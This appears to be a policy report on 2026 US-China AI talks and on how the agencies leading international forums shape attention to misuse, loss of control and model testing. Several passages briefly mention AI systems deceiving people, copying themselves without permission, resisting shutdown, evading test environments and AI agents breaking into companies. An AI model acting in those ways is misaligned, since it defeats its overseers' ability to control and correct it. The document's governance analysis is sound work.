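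Bessent, Greer and He met on Sunday 20 September, and Bessent afterwards called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). The officials clearly spent time on AI, but Xinhua and the other public accounts do not show how much time or how they divided it between risks. The best clue is Berkowitz's report that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel.

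The presidents approved the channel within a week. Both governments confirmed it on 26 September and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, to discuss both risks and benefits. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. The White House presented the AI channel among agreements on very different matters, including shipping tolls and Iran's nuclear programme, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

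The incident channel is the most concrete result of the 2026 talks, but the governments have published only an outline. Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If an AI agent from one country turned up in the other's military network, officials might need both the incident channel and the military crisis line, and a trade official might be the wrong person to receive the first call.

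The idea of such a channel is also older than the Treasury's role. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and Wang already seemed serious in 2023 about a hotline for AI emergencies. The idea outlasted the officials who led the Geneva talks and a change of American president, so its appeal to governments probably had little to do with which officials were leading.

Agreeing on a channel doesn't guarantee that officials will use it. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a veteran American diplomat recalls that China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The diplomat also warns that agreed mechanisms can go unused, as they did during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon.

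### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent described the agenda more fully to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

Evaluation was now explicitly on the American agenda. The phrase about human judgement may refer to loss of control, but it is general enough to cover either a model that resists shutdown or an officer who trusts a model's advice too readily. In the speech, Bessent only named these subjects as part of what he expected to happen. Press accounts of the Shenzhen summit focus on the presidents and do not describe specialists comparing tests.

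Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific leaders. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a summary on a financial news site, adds that the presidents discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition.

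The next day, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. A week later, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

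The military understanding is therefore one side's description of a conversation. It could be much broader than the Lima statement, which covers a single kind of decision, but it is also vaguer. A human could be "involved" by approving every target, or only by switching on a system that then picks targets for hours. Both governments have publicly endorsed human control in general, but they may not agree on anything more specific.

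It was also strange for a treasury secretary to announce a limit on military AI. Neither Bessent nor He Lifeng commands armed forces. If a lead agency could put only its own specialities on the agenda, such a limit would be one of the least likely results of a channel run by finance and trade officials. It more likely came from the presidents' own conversation.

The presidents may return to the subject soon. After the Beijing visit, AI Safety in China said they might meet up to three more times in 2026. They have since met in Washington and Shenzhen, and the United States will host the G20 summit in December.

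### What the Treasury's lead explains

The 2026 talks count against a simple version of the claim about lead agencies, that finance and trade officials will discuss markets and neglect the testing and control of AI. Between May and November, Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly raised misuse, testing before release, human judgement, serious incidents and military decisions. Technology and security officials led the American team at the earlier Geneva meeting, but the readouts mentioned only misuse.

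However, this comparison probably makes 2026 look better than it should. Four people who attended the Geneva talks have described a discussion of runaway AI that the readouts left out. Similar accounts of the New York meeting may take years to appear, and they could show that testing featured heavily in the public language but took up very little of the meeting.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the lead agency affected where the agenda started but did not prevent it from growing. Bessent's first public goal was to keep dangerous tools away from criminals and other non-state actors, which is the AI risk a finance ministry is most likely to notice. The subjects furthest from the Treasury's work came later, after other people had had months to suggest them. This evidence is thin, because a government alarmed by Mythos might have started with hacking under any lead.

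More capable models are the best explanation for the timing. Sullivan said in May that the administration's attitude had changed "in the past few weeks", which was after Anthropic's announcement but before Bessent and He had held any formal talks on AI. Events over the summer added to the pressure. In early September, Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that incidents involving advanced AI systems were becoming more common, and found it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official talks. An arms-control office would have faced the same models and incidents if it had been the lead agency.

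Trump's instructions also mattered. Bessent said in the November speech that the new dialogue had begun on the president's orders, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). But an order to talk leaves most of the agenda open. In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead in AI, and by November Bessent was promising to compare testing methods. This suggests that officials below the president decided at least some of the details, possibly at the Treasury or at other agencies that commented on its plans.

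Chinese interest in safety had also grown since Geneva. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark found its results similar to Anthropic's. In May 2026, Xiao of Tsinghua proposed technical exchanges on evaluation and a way to communicate about incidents, and warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two sides to share evaluation methods and discuss loss of control. Bessent made similar proposals in public only months later.

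The order of events makes it unlikely that the Treasury invented the wider agenda, but it does not show that Bessent took the ideas from Chinese researchers. Before the September meetings, the heads of American AI companies asked for coordination on safety standards, and the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to define urgent safety concerns and share research. A negotiator from any department could have read these proposals.

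The Chinese government was more cautious than its researchers. A few days before New York, its foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering" about AI and rejected calls by American companies to slow down. Cai also wrote that China would not join risk assessments that the United States had designed alone. If practical work on testing begins, who writes the tests may become a bigger obstacle than which department leads the delegation.

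### Tariffs and chips on the same agenda

Having the Treasury lead the talks may have had more effect on what the two governments discussed alongside AI. According to BigGo Finance, the Shenzhen talks covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions and larger Chinese purchases of American farm products. The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

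Trade officials could offer looser chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, but Singer argues that Washington should reject any such "chips for safety" deal. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI talks. They think each side should share methods for its own benefit, without asking for anything in return.

The public evidence so far suggests that there was no deal on chips. Xi endorsed human control of AI even though the United States had tightened its chip controls. In Geneva, by contrast, American restrictions reportedly dominated the discussion. The wider economic talks may have given Chinese officials another place to complain about chips, so they did not need to use the AI talks for that. But by 2026 they also had stronger reasons of their own to discuss safety. Tariff cuts might have helped too, since the two governments could have made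 such a bargain without recording it in any text.

Combining AI with trade has drawbacks. In New York, AI shared a few hours with tariffs and rare earths, which are urgent for both governments and have powerful lobbies behind them. Combining the subjects also makes the AI talks depend on the trade relationship. The two sides agreed in Shenzhen to maintain a trade truce that was due to expire in January 2027. If the truce breaks down, He and Bessent may stop meeting, and discussions of testing and incidents could stop with them. A separate technical dialogue might survive a trade dispute, although the Geneva dialogue did not continue after an American election.

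## AI talks led by technology, defence, justice and trade officials

Most governments take no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing and have discussed AI in larger forums. Technology ministries have run most of the AI summits, arms-control diplomats have handled military AI, human-rights lawyers have written a treaty, and trade negotiators have agreed on clauses that could affect who may examine an AI company's software. The three levels of attention apply to all of the resulting texts, but most of the texts are voluntary, so even the highest level often means a promise that nobody can enforce.

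### The AI summits

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology organised it at Bletchley Park that November, and 28 countries attended, including China and the United States. The declaration from the AI Safety Summit (2023) warned of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and misuse and control each had a roundtable on the first day. The governments also made a loose commitment by including evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing in their shared agenda.

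The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which technology ministers agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, describes two ways a model could pose a severe risk. It might help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also planned to share evaluation datasets and write testing guidelines together. No other summit text covers these subjects as fully. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the statement, but China attended and did not join, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

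In February 2025, the Élysée, the French president's office, issued the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) in Paris. A nearly final draft that the Council of the European Union (2025) circulated four days earlier has one short paragraph on safety. In it, governments praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. They set no thresholds and do not mention loss of control or model testing.

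People discussed these subjects in Paris, but mostly outside the main summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that some side events focused on loss of human control. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, companies presented their safety plans in hotels around the city. Britain refused to sign the summit statement, partly because the statement did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The United States also refused, reportedly because of the statement's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusion and the environment.

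India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology led the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) covers access to AI, skills, science and energy use, but not misuse or loss of control. On testing, the participants only recognised a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons", a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. However, Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* notes that one of the summit's seven working groups dealt with trusted AI, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports several discussions of safety and testing. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told BOOM in *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* that people had discussed loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever". Brakel has an interest in saying so, but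 his account resembles what CSIS found in Paris.

### Did the office or the emphasis change first?

In Britain the emphasis came first. Sunak had chosen safety as the subject before the department organised the meeting.

In France the two are harder to separate, because President Macron controlled both. RUSI reports that France renamed the event when it won the right to host it. Macron's envoy, Anne Bouverot, later explained the change by saying that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" (interview quoted in Neuillé, 2025, *From Safety To Action*). CSIS says Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investment, and France announced more than €109 billion in investment. The change looks much more like Macron's choice of message than a result of the lead office's habits.

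The Indian summit is more informative because India gave the job back to a technology ministry, as Britain had, yet the resulting text is even further from Bletchley's than the French one. If technology ministries tended to steer talks towards testing and control, the Indian summit should have moved the series back in that direction. Differences in technical staff cannot fully explain this result. The British department employed a taskforce of AI researchers in 2023, so it knew more about these dangers than a typical technology ministry, but India's ministry had also set up an AI safety institute by 2025.

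Other writers put more weight on the host. The Atlantic Council argues that a summit succeeds or fails because of the host's commitment, resources and priorities. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, describe each summit as a tussle between the host's aims and those of the AI industry. India wanted a summit open to the public, and 300,000 people came. Such a summit was unlikely to produce the same text as the closed meeting at Bletchley, whichever ministry ran it.

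Switzerland will host the next summit in June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss government has chosen Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who used to direct CERN, to carry out two priorities: using AI for innovation and social progress, and developing it reliably and responsibly. If the summit gives more time to testing than New Delhi did, it will be hard to tell whether the reason is Gianotti's scientific background or the priorities she was given.

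### The testing institutes

The summits also produced a smaller group of specialists, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). In November 2024, it brought together government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU, all of which still belong. China and India are not members. The institutes planned to do research, build common testing practices and agree on how to interpret the results.

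In December 2025 the group removed "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on measurement. The UK had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name, days after the Paris summit. These changes weaken the case that the lead agency affects which risks governments discuss, because the emphasis changed while the institutes stayed in place.

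The technical work continued under the new name. The British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a 2026 meeting in Seoul and the network's first joint guidance. It explains how to choose a benchmark, record test settings and score answers so that two institutes can compare their results. It also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A dangerous model may look harmless if testers give it poor instructions or no tools.

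The institutes therefore spend more working time on evaluation than any of the larger forums do. A Canadian paper addresses misuse by advising testers to publish their methods but withhold sensitive details about cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. It is less clear how much time the institutes spend on loss of control, though they plan to focus next on AI agents.

### Arms controllers and military AI

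The State Department's arms-control bureau issued a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, according to *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The version that other countries endorsed that November is voluntary. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* quotes its statement that endorsing governments should "minimize unintended bias and accidents". They should also test their systems rigorously and be able to disengage or deactivate any that behave in unintended ways.

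An arms-control office thus gave loss of control more attention than the technology ministry did in New Delhi. But the wording probably came from the US Defense Department, which had adopted almost the same phrase about deactivating systems in its 2020 AI principles. Officers work beside these machines, so a weapon that doesn't respond to its operators is an obvious problem for them. This is some of the better evidence that a department's knowledge can enter an international text, although a different department issued this one.

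The commitment relies on the off switch working, so it fits a faulty drone better than an AI agent that has copied itself to other computers. The declaration concerns what armies do with their own systems, so it has little bearing on criminals who misuse AI.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) address similar issues. Foreign and defence ministries ran the first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and the 2024 text named both malicious use and unintended consequences. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and its text invited participants to start putting the earlier principles into practice (REAIM, 2026). The 2026 text's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessments and robust testing, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

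Support fell, although the text became more practical. More than 50 countries endorsed the first REAIM document and more than 60 the second, but RSIS (2026) counted only 40 endorsements soon after A Coruña. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 countries, but does not include the United States or China. The United States endorsed the earlier documents, so a change in American policy explains its absence better than the type of official who ran the meeting.

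### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Disarmament diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and other arms. At the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the plan shrank over the last two days:

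- By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets. One proposal would have replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
- On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed sure what that was.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, delegates considered a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
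- By 3:30 the draft contained neither the word "negotiate" nor the prohibitions and restrictions.

The governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain unsettled. The consensus rule lets any country, including Russia and the United States, veto a binding version. Løvold works for an organisation that favours a treaty, and part of the account relies on delegates' hallway remarks. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

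The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed the delegation to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, any Russian diplomat, from whatever ministry, would have had to refuse. Diplomats with similar training and experience represented both the supporters and the opponents of a treaty, so their profession can't explain the disagreement.

The choice of lead agency may explain what negotiators spent their time on in talks on autonomous weapons. In these talks, "human control" mostly means how much a commander must know and decide before a weapon attacks. If operators ordered a drone to choose its own targets and it killed civilians, the case would be central to the talks, even though the operators had not lost control of the drone. A drone that failed to return to base when ordered would fit less easily into a discussion about the laws of war.

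### Human-rights lawyers and national defence

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 members, adopted a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Non-members, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations. Human-rights law shaped the text, although the chair of the negotiating committee, Thomas Schneider, came from Switzerland's communications office.

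Countries that ratify the convention must take measures against one form of misuse, the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions. They must also assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and require testing before first use "where appropriate". The convention does not directly address AI systems that escape their developers' control. Its general duties on oversight and reliability might cover some of these systems, but a government could meet those duties without considering loss of control.

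Two exclusions make this less likely. The convention generally does not apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore lose control of a model during internal tests, when the convention may not apply. The convention also excludes national defence entirely, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

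The Council of Europe's founding statute, signed in 1949, excludes defence from the organisation's work. The human-rights lawyers therefore had little choice about the defence exclusion, and it is not strong evidence that they neglect military risks. Governments could have sent defence officials to the negotiations and still ended up with the same exclusion. Their decision to negotiate at the Council of Europe, which they made knowing this limit, mattered more than whom they sent.

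### The UN's civilian panel and its disarmament track

The UN also separates military from non-military AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI without recommending policies, and a global dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern AI. Both deal only with non-military AI, while the Assembly's disarmament committee handles military AI. The UN divides its work on space in a similar way.

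The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister for the environment, transport, energy and communications, spoke for about 40 governments and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. All three can involve misuse, and none requires losing control of an AI system. But one speech at a large meeting is poor evidence of how the delegates divided their time.

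The UN's disarmament research institute hosted a separate conference on AI and security in Geneva that summer, which attracted other specialists. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former American official who had spoken there, says that China and the United States both worry about malicious non-state actors using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and also mentions the risk of unintended conflict. A disarmament meeting thus took up dangers from models that anyone might buy, just as the forums on state hacking had taken up ransomware.

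The boundary could still cause trouble when civilians and soldiers use the same model. The UN's scientists could assess how often it misleads a doctor, but assessing how often it misleads an army officer would be outside their mandate. Another limit, Edelman points out, is that "intergovernmental" talks generally leave out companies and civil society. AI companies know the most about how their models behave, so delegates at a UN forum might discuss loss of control very little simply because the people who have seen the warning signs are absent.

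### Trade clauses on source code

Trade negotiators have affected AI testing, perhaps without meaning to. Many trade agreements forbid governments to make a foreign company hand over its source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of selling its software. They do so because companies fear that a government might pass the code to a local competitor.

Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, protects source code and any algorithm expressed in it. Regulators and courts may still require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure.

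The CPTPP, a trade agreement among mainly Pacific countries, has an older and in some ways narrower clause, Article 14.17. It does not mention algorithms, covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It lets governments require a company to change its code to comply with the law, but has no express exception for a regulator's investigation. Both agreements also contain general exceptions, such as for measures necessary to protect life or health, and broader exceptions for essential security.

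Suppose Canada banned the sale of any advanced AI model until officials had inspected its code. An American developer could argue that USMCA forbids this condition of sale. It could add that the word "specific" limits the exception to particular cases, such as a suspected breach of the law, and so rules out routine inspection of every new model. If Canada relied on the general exception for life and health, it would have to defend the inspection as necessary, and the developer could reply that testing the model from the outside would be enough. The prospect of a dispute might discourage Canada from passing the law, even if it would eventually win.

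Canada would have good answers. The exception mentions inspections and examinations, and checking one named model before its release is arguably specific. The security exception lets each government take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security, and that judgment would be hard to challenge if the model could help someone build a weapon. A voluntary test would not break the rule, because the government would not be requiring anything.

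Most evaluations also don't need source code, because testers usually send a model questions or tasks and study what it does. Some deeper tests require the model's weights, the numbers set during training, but weights are not obviously source code. USMCA defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem. A company might claim that its trained model fits this definition, and a dispute panel would then have to decide.

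The clauses are therefore a small obstacle to most current government testing, but they could become a larger one if governments began to license models and insisted on inspecting their inner workings. The EU's AI Act suggests that regulators want this option but expect to need it rarely. Under the act, authorities may demand a high-risk system's source code only if other ways of checking the system have failed or proved insufficient.

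The clauses protect only companies from other member countries, so USMCA does not stop the American government from demanding code from an American developer. The United States does not belong to the CPTPP, so Britain, which joined in December 2024, has no obligations to American developers under that agreement.

Newer agreements differ on access to source code. The digital trade agreement that the EU and Singapore signed in May 2025 lets regulators see code before or after a product goes on sale, to check that it complies with the law. This would make routine testing much easier to defend. The United States signed an agreement with Malaysia in October 2025 that bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to provide source code as a condition of doing business there, but does not place the same obligation on the United States.

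American policy has also changed without a change of lead agency. The Office of the US Trade Representative negotiated the USMCA clause under Donald Trump. It withdrew its support for a similar rule at the World Trade Organization in October 2023, under Joe Biden, to leave Congress more room to regulate technology companies. After Trump returned, the United States included a source code provision in its agreement with Malaysia. If trade officials' habits determined the American position, it should have stayed much the same. The clauses' age probably also helps explain why they omit misuse and loss of control. Negotiators had drafted the CPTPP article by 2016, when few people outside the field worried about either risk.

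### Comparing the forums

The table uses "absent" for a subject that a text does not name.

| Forum | Who led | Misuse | Loss of control | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Technology ministry | Working time | Working time | Loose commitment to develop tools |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Technology ministries | Commitment to define thresholds | Commitment to define thresholds | Commitment to share methods |
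| Paris summit, 2025 | President's office | Named, as a risk to information | Absent | Absent |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Technology ministry | Absent | Absent | Working time |
| Network of testing institutes, from 2024 | Government testers | Named | Unclear | Working time and joint guidance |
| US declaration on military AI, 2023 | Arms-control bureau | Absent | Voluntary commitment | Voluntary commitment |
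| REAIM summits, 2023–2026 | Foreign and defence ministries | Named | Named | Voluntary commitment |
| Autonomous-weapons talks, to November 2026 | Disarmament diplomats | Working time, on unlawful attacks | Working time, on human control of weapons | Named |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Human-rights lawyers | Binding, on harm to democracy | Absent | Binding, "where appropriate" |
| UN panel and dialogue, from 2025 | Diplomats and various ministries | Named | Unclear | Unclear |
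| Source-code clauses | Trade officials | Absent | Absent | Absent, but with binding limits on access to code |

Talks led by technology ministries appear near both the top and the bottom of the scale, so the type of lead agency does little to predict where talks fall on it. When the talks took place and which countries joined may predict more. Bletchley had 28 countries, while 87 endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including China, Russia and the United States. A text that all of them can accept will usually be weaker. Several governments had also changed their attitudes to safety by the time of New Delhi, most visibly the US government.

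Comparing meetings held close together removes some of these differences. The A Coruña and New Delhi summits took place about two weeks apart in February 2026. The A Coruña text, from foreign and defence officials, included commitments to testing and human responsibility, while the New Delhi text, from a technology ministry, was much vaguer. But the United States endorsed only the New Delhi text, and the A Coruña group may have been able to promise more because the reluctant countries had stayed out.

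Two texts from May 2024 allow a closer comparison. The Council of Europe adopted its convention on 17 May, five days before the technology ministers issued their statement in Seoul. Fifteen of the 27 countries in the Seoul statement had also helped negotiate the convention, including Britain, France, Japan and the United States. In both cases, these governments had the same leaders and knew about the same models. The technology ministers wrote about biological weapons and models that evade human oversight, but the convention's negotiators mentioned neither.

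This is the best evidence in these cases that the choice of officials matters, though the two groups also had different tasks. The convention's negotiators had a mandate to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and they were writing binding rules meant to last for decades. The ministers were writing a voluntary statement for a series of summits that had begun with a focus on safety. If a government had sent its technology minister to negotiate the convention, it would probably have obtained a slightly different text on human rights and little more on loss of control.

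## Joining those who can test AI models to those who can negotiate

The testing institutes have spent more time on evaluation than any other group in international talks on AI, but they cannot commit their governments to much. The Asia Society calls this problem the expertise-authority gap: the people who know most about testing advanced models usually have no power to regulate companies or make promises abroad, and the people with that power usually can't judge a test. If Chinese officials announce that a model has passed a safety test, a trade negotiator may not know what to ask to find out whether the test was any good, while an engineer would know but could not promise anything in return for the answers.

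The Asia Society divides the work of governing advanced AI into five functions: testing models, reviewing threats to national security, weighing the effects on industry, dealing with other governments, and making the political decision. It finds that no agency in either country performs all five. It accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental obstacles, but argues that this gap helps explain why talks may achieve little even when both presidents want them to succeed.

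### What the American agencies can do

The government's main civilian testers work at the Commerce Department's CAISI. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within months. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause its public reports. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

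Two former officials told reporters that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others hope that the centre will gain money and influence. Both could happen. If CAISSI's engineers seemed close to the president, foreign governments might take them more seriously but trust their test results less.

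The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories can test models against secret knowledge of nuclear weapons. They have also helped Anthropic develop software that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and other companies are learning the method through an industry group. The laboratories cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The Asia Society thinks the nuclear risks of AI may be among the easiest subjects for an early exchange with China, because neither government wants anyone else to obtain nuclear weapons. Hacking is a much more sensitive subject because the United States accuses China of breaking into its infrastructure and stealing its companies' secrets.

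The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. It has expert hackers and more influence than most other agencies involved. It also has a key role in the government's new testing programme, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust an American spy agency at a safety meeting, and the Asia Society doubts that the NSA belongs in the first rounds of talks.

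The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cyber policy from the White House and has tried to take the lead on advanced AI. His office has expertise in defending networks but does not specialise in testing models. The Treasury has the president's authority to talk to Beijing but has only a small staff for the task and little experience with AI. The State Department's arms-control bureau could draft a good agreement on warning another government about an accident, but it would have to ask other agencies what the warning should contain.

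The gap can also exist within a single department. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing body, cannot block a model, but the department also administers export controls, which the government used on 12 June 2026 to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from public use altogether. By July, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos to approved American users. American officials can therefore act quickly against a model, but in this case they used rules designed to keep technology from foreigners.

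In October President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal work on AI. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the group answers to the president and his chief of staff, and includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent is also a member. The group could narrow the gap by bringing Bessent, the main negotiator with China, together with security officials who understand the technology. Fortune's list of members, which may be incomplete, includes no one from CAISI.

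### How hacking became the test for review

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several of these agencies a shared task. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, must develop a classified test of how well models can hack, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department's standards institute. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A company with such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order does not authorise a licensing system.

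The threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability. A model that could help someone design a biological virus, or one that resisted shutdown, would not meet it unless the model was also good at hacking. Agencies can still test for these dangers separately, as the nuclear laboratories do. The order allows coordination with other agencies but names neither the Energy Department nor the State Department. The officials with the most experience negotiating limits on weapons therefore have no assigned role in deciding which models are dangerous.

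The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. It also describes a memorandum Trump issued three days after the order, telling national-security agencies to make sure that any AI they adopt is "steerable, and controllable". The administration therefore treated control as a requirement for the government's own systems, but not as a reason to review a company's model.

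The focus on hacking fits the claim that an official's department shapes the agenda, because Cairncross's office played a major part in drafting the order. But the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos that spring could explain that focus just as well.

Later events are slightly better evidence of departmental influence. The White House finished the testing framework at the start of August, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies, and it still concerned models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Testing how well a model hacks on request does not show whether it will hack without being asked. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged federal agencies to test more rigorously for models that evade their test environments, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around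 AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

Officials may have had too little time to change the framework before its 1 August deadline. It may also contain tests of unprompted behaviour that outsiders do not know about. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it still had not published the framework by 10 September.

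The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. At home, this would help experts work more closely with the officials who decide, but it would do less for diplomacy, because centres that do secret military work would make awkward partners for Chinese researchers.

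### What the Chinese bodies can do

China also divides the work between many bodies. The Asia Society described their roles in mid-2026:

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Represent China and negotiate general principles | Cannot test models or direct more powerful ministries |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Require security assessments and registration for generative AI services | Concentrates on online content, algorithms and data |
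| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Set industrial policy and technical standards | Does not specialise in the risks of advanced models |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plan investment and computing infrastructure, and intervene in sensitive technology cases | Is not mainly a technical agency |
| Police and state-security ministries | Investigate hacking and protect networks | Rarely discuss their work openly |
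| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Connect researchers, some of whom test models | Has no government authority |

The foreign ministry's North American and arms-control departments normally discuss different subjects, but they have a similar ability to evaluate an AI model. Both would need to borrow testers, and the ministry often relies on outside experts, such as those at Tsinghua University.

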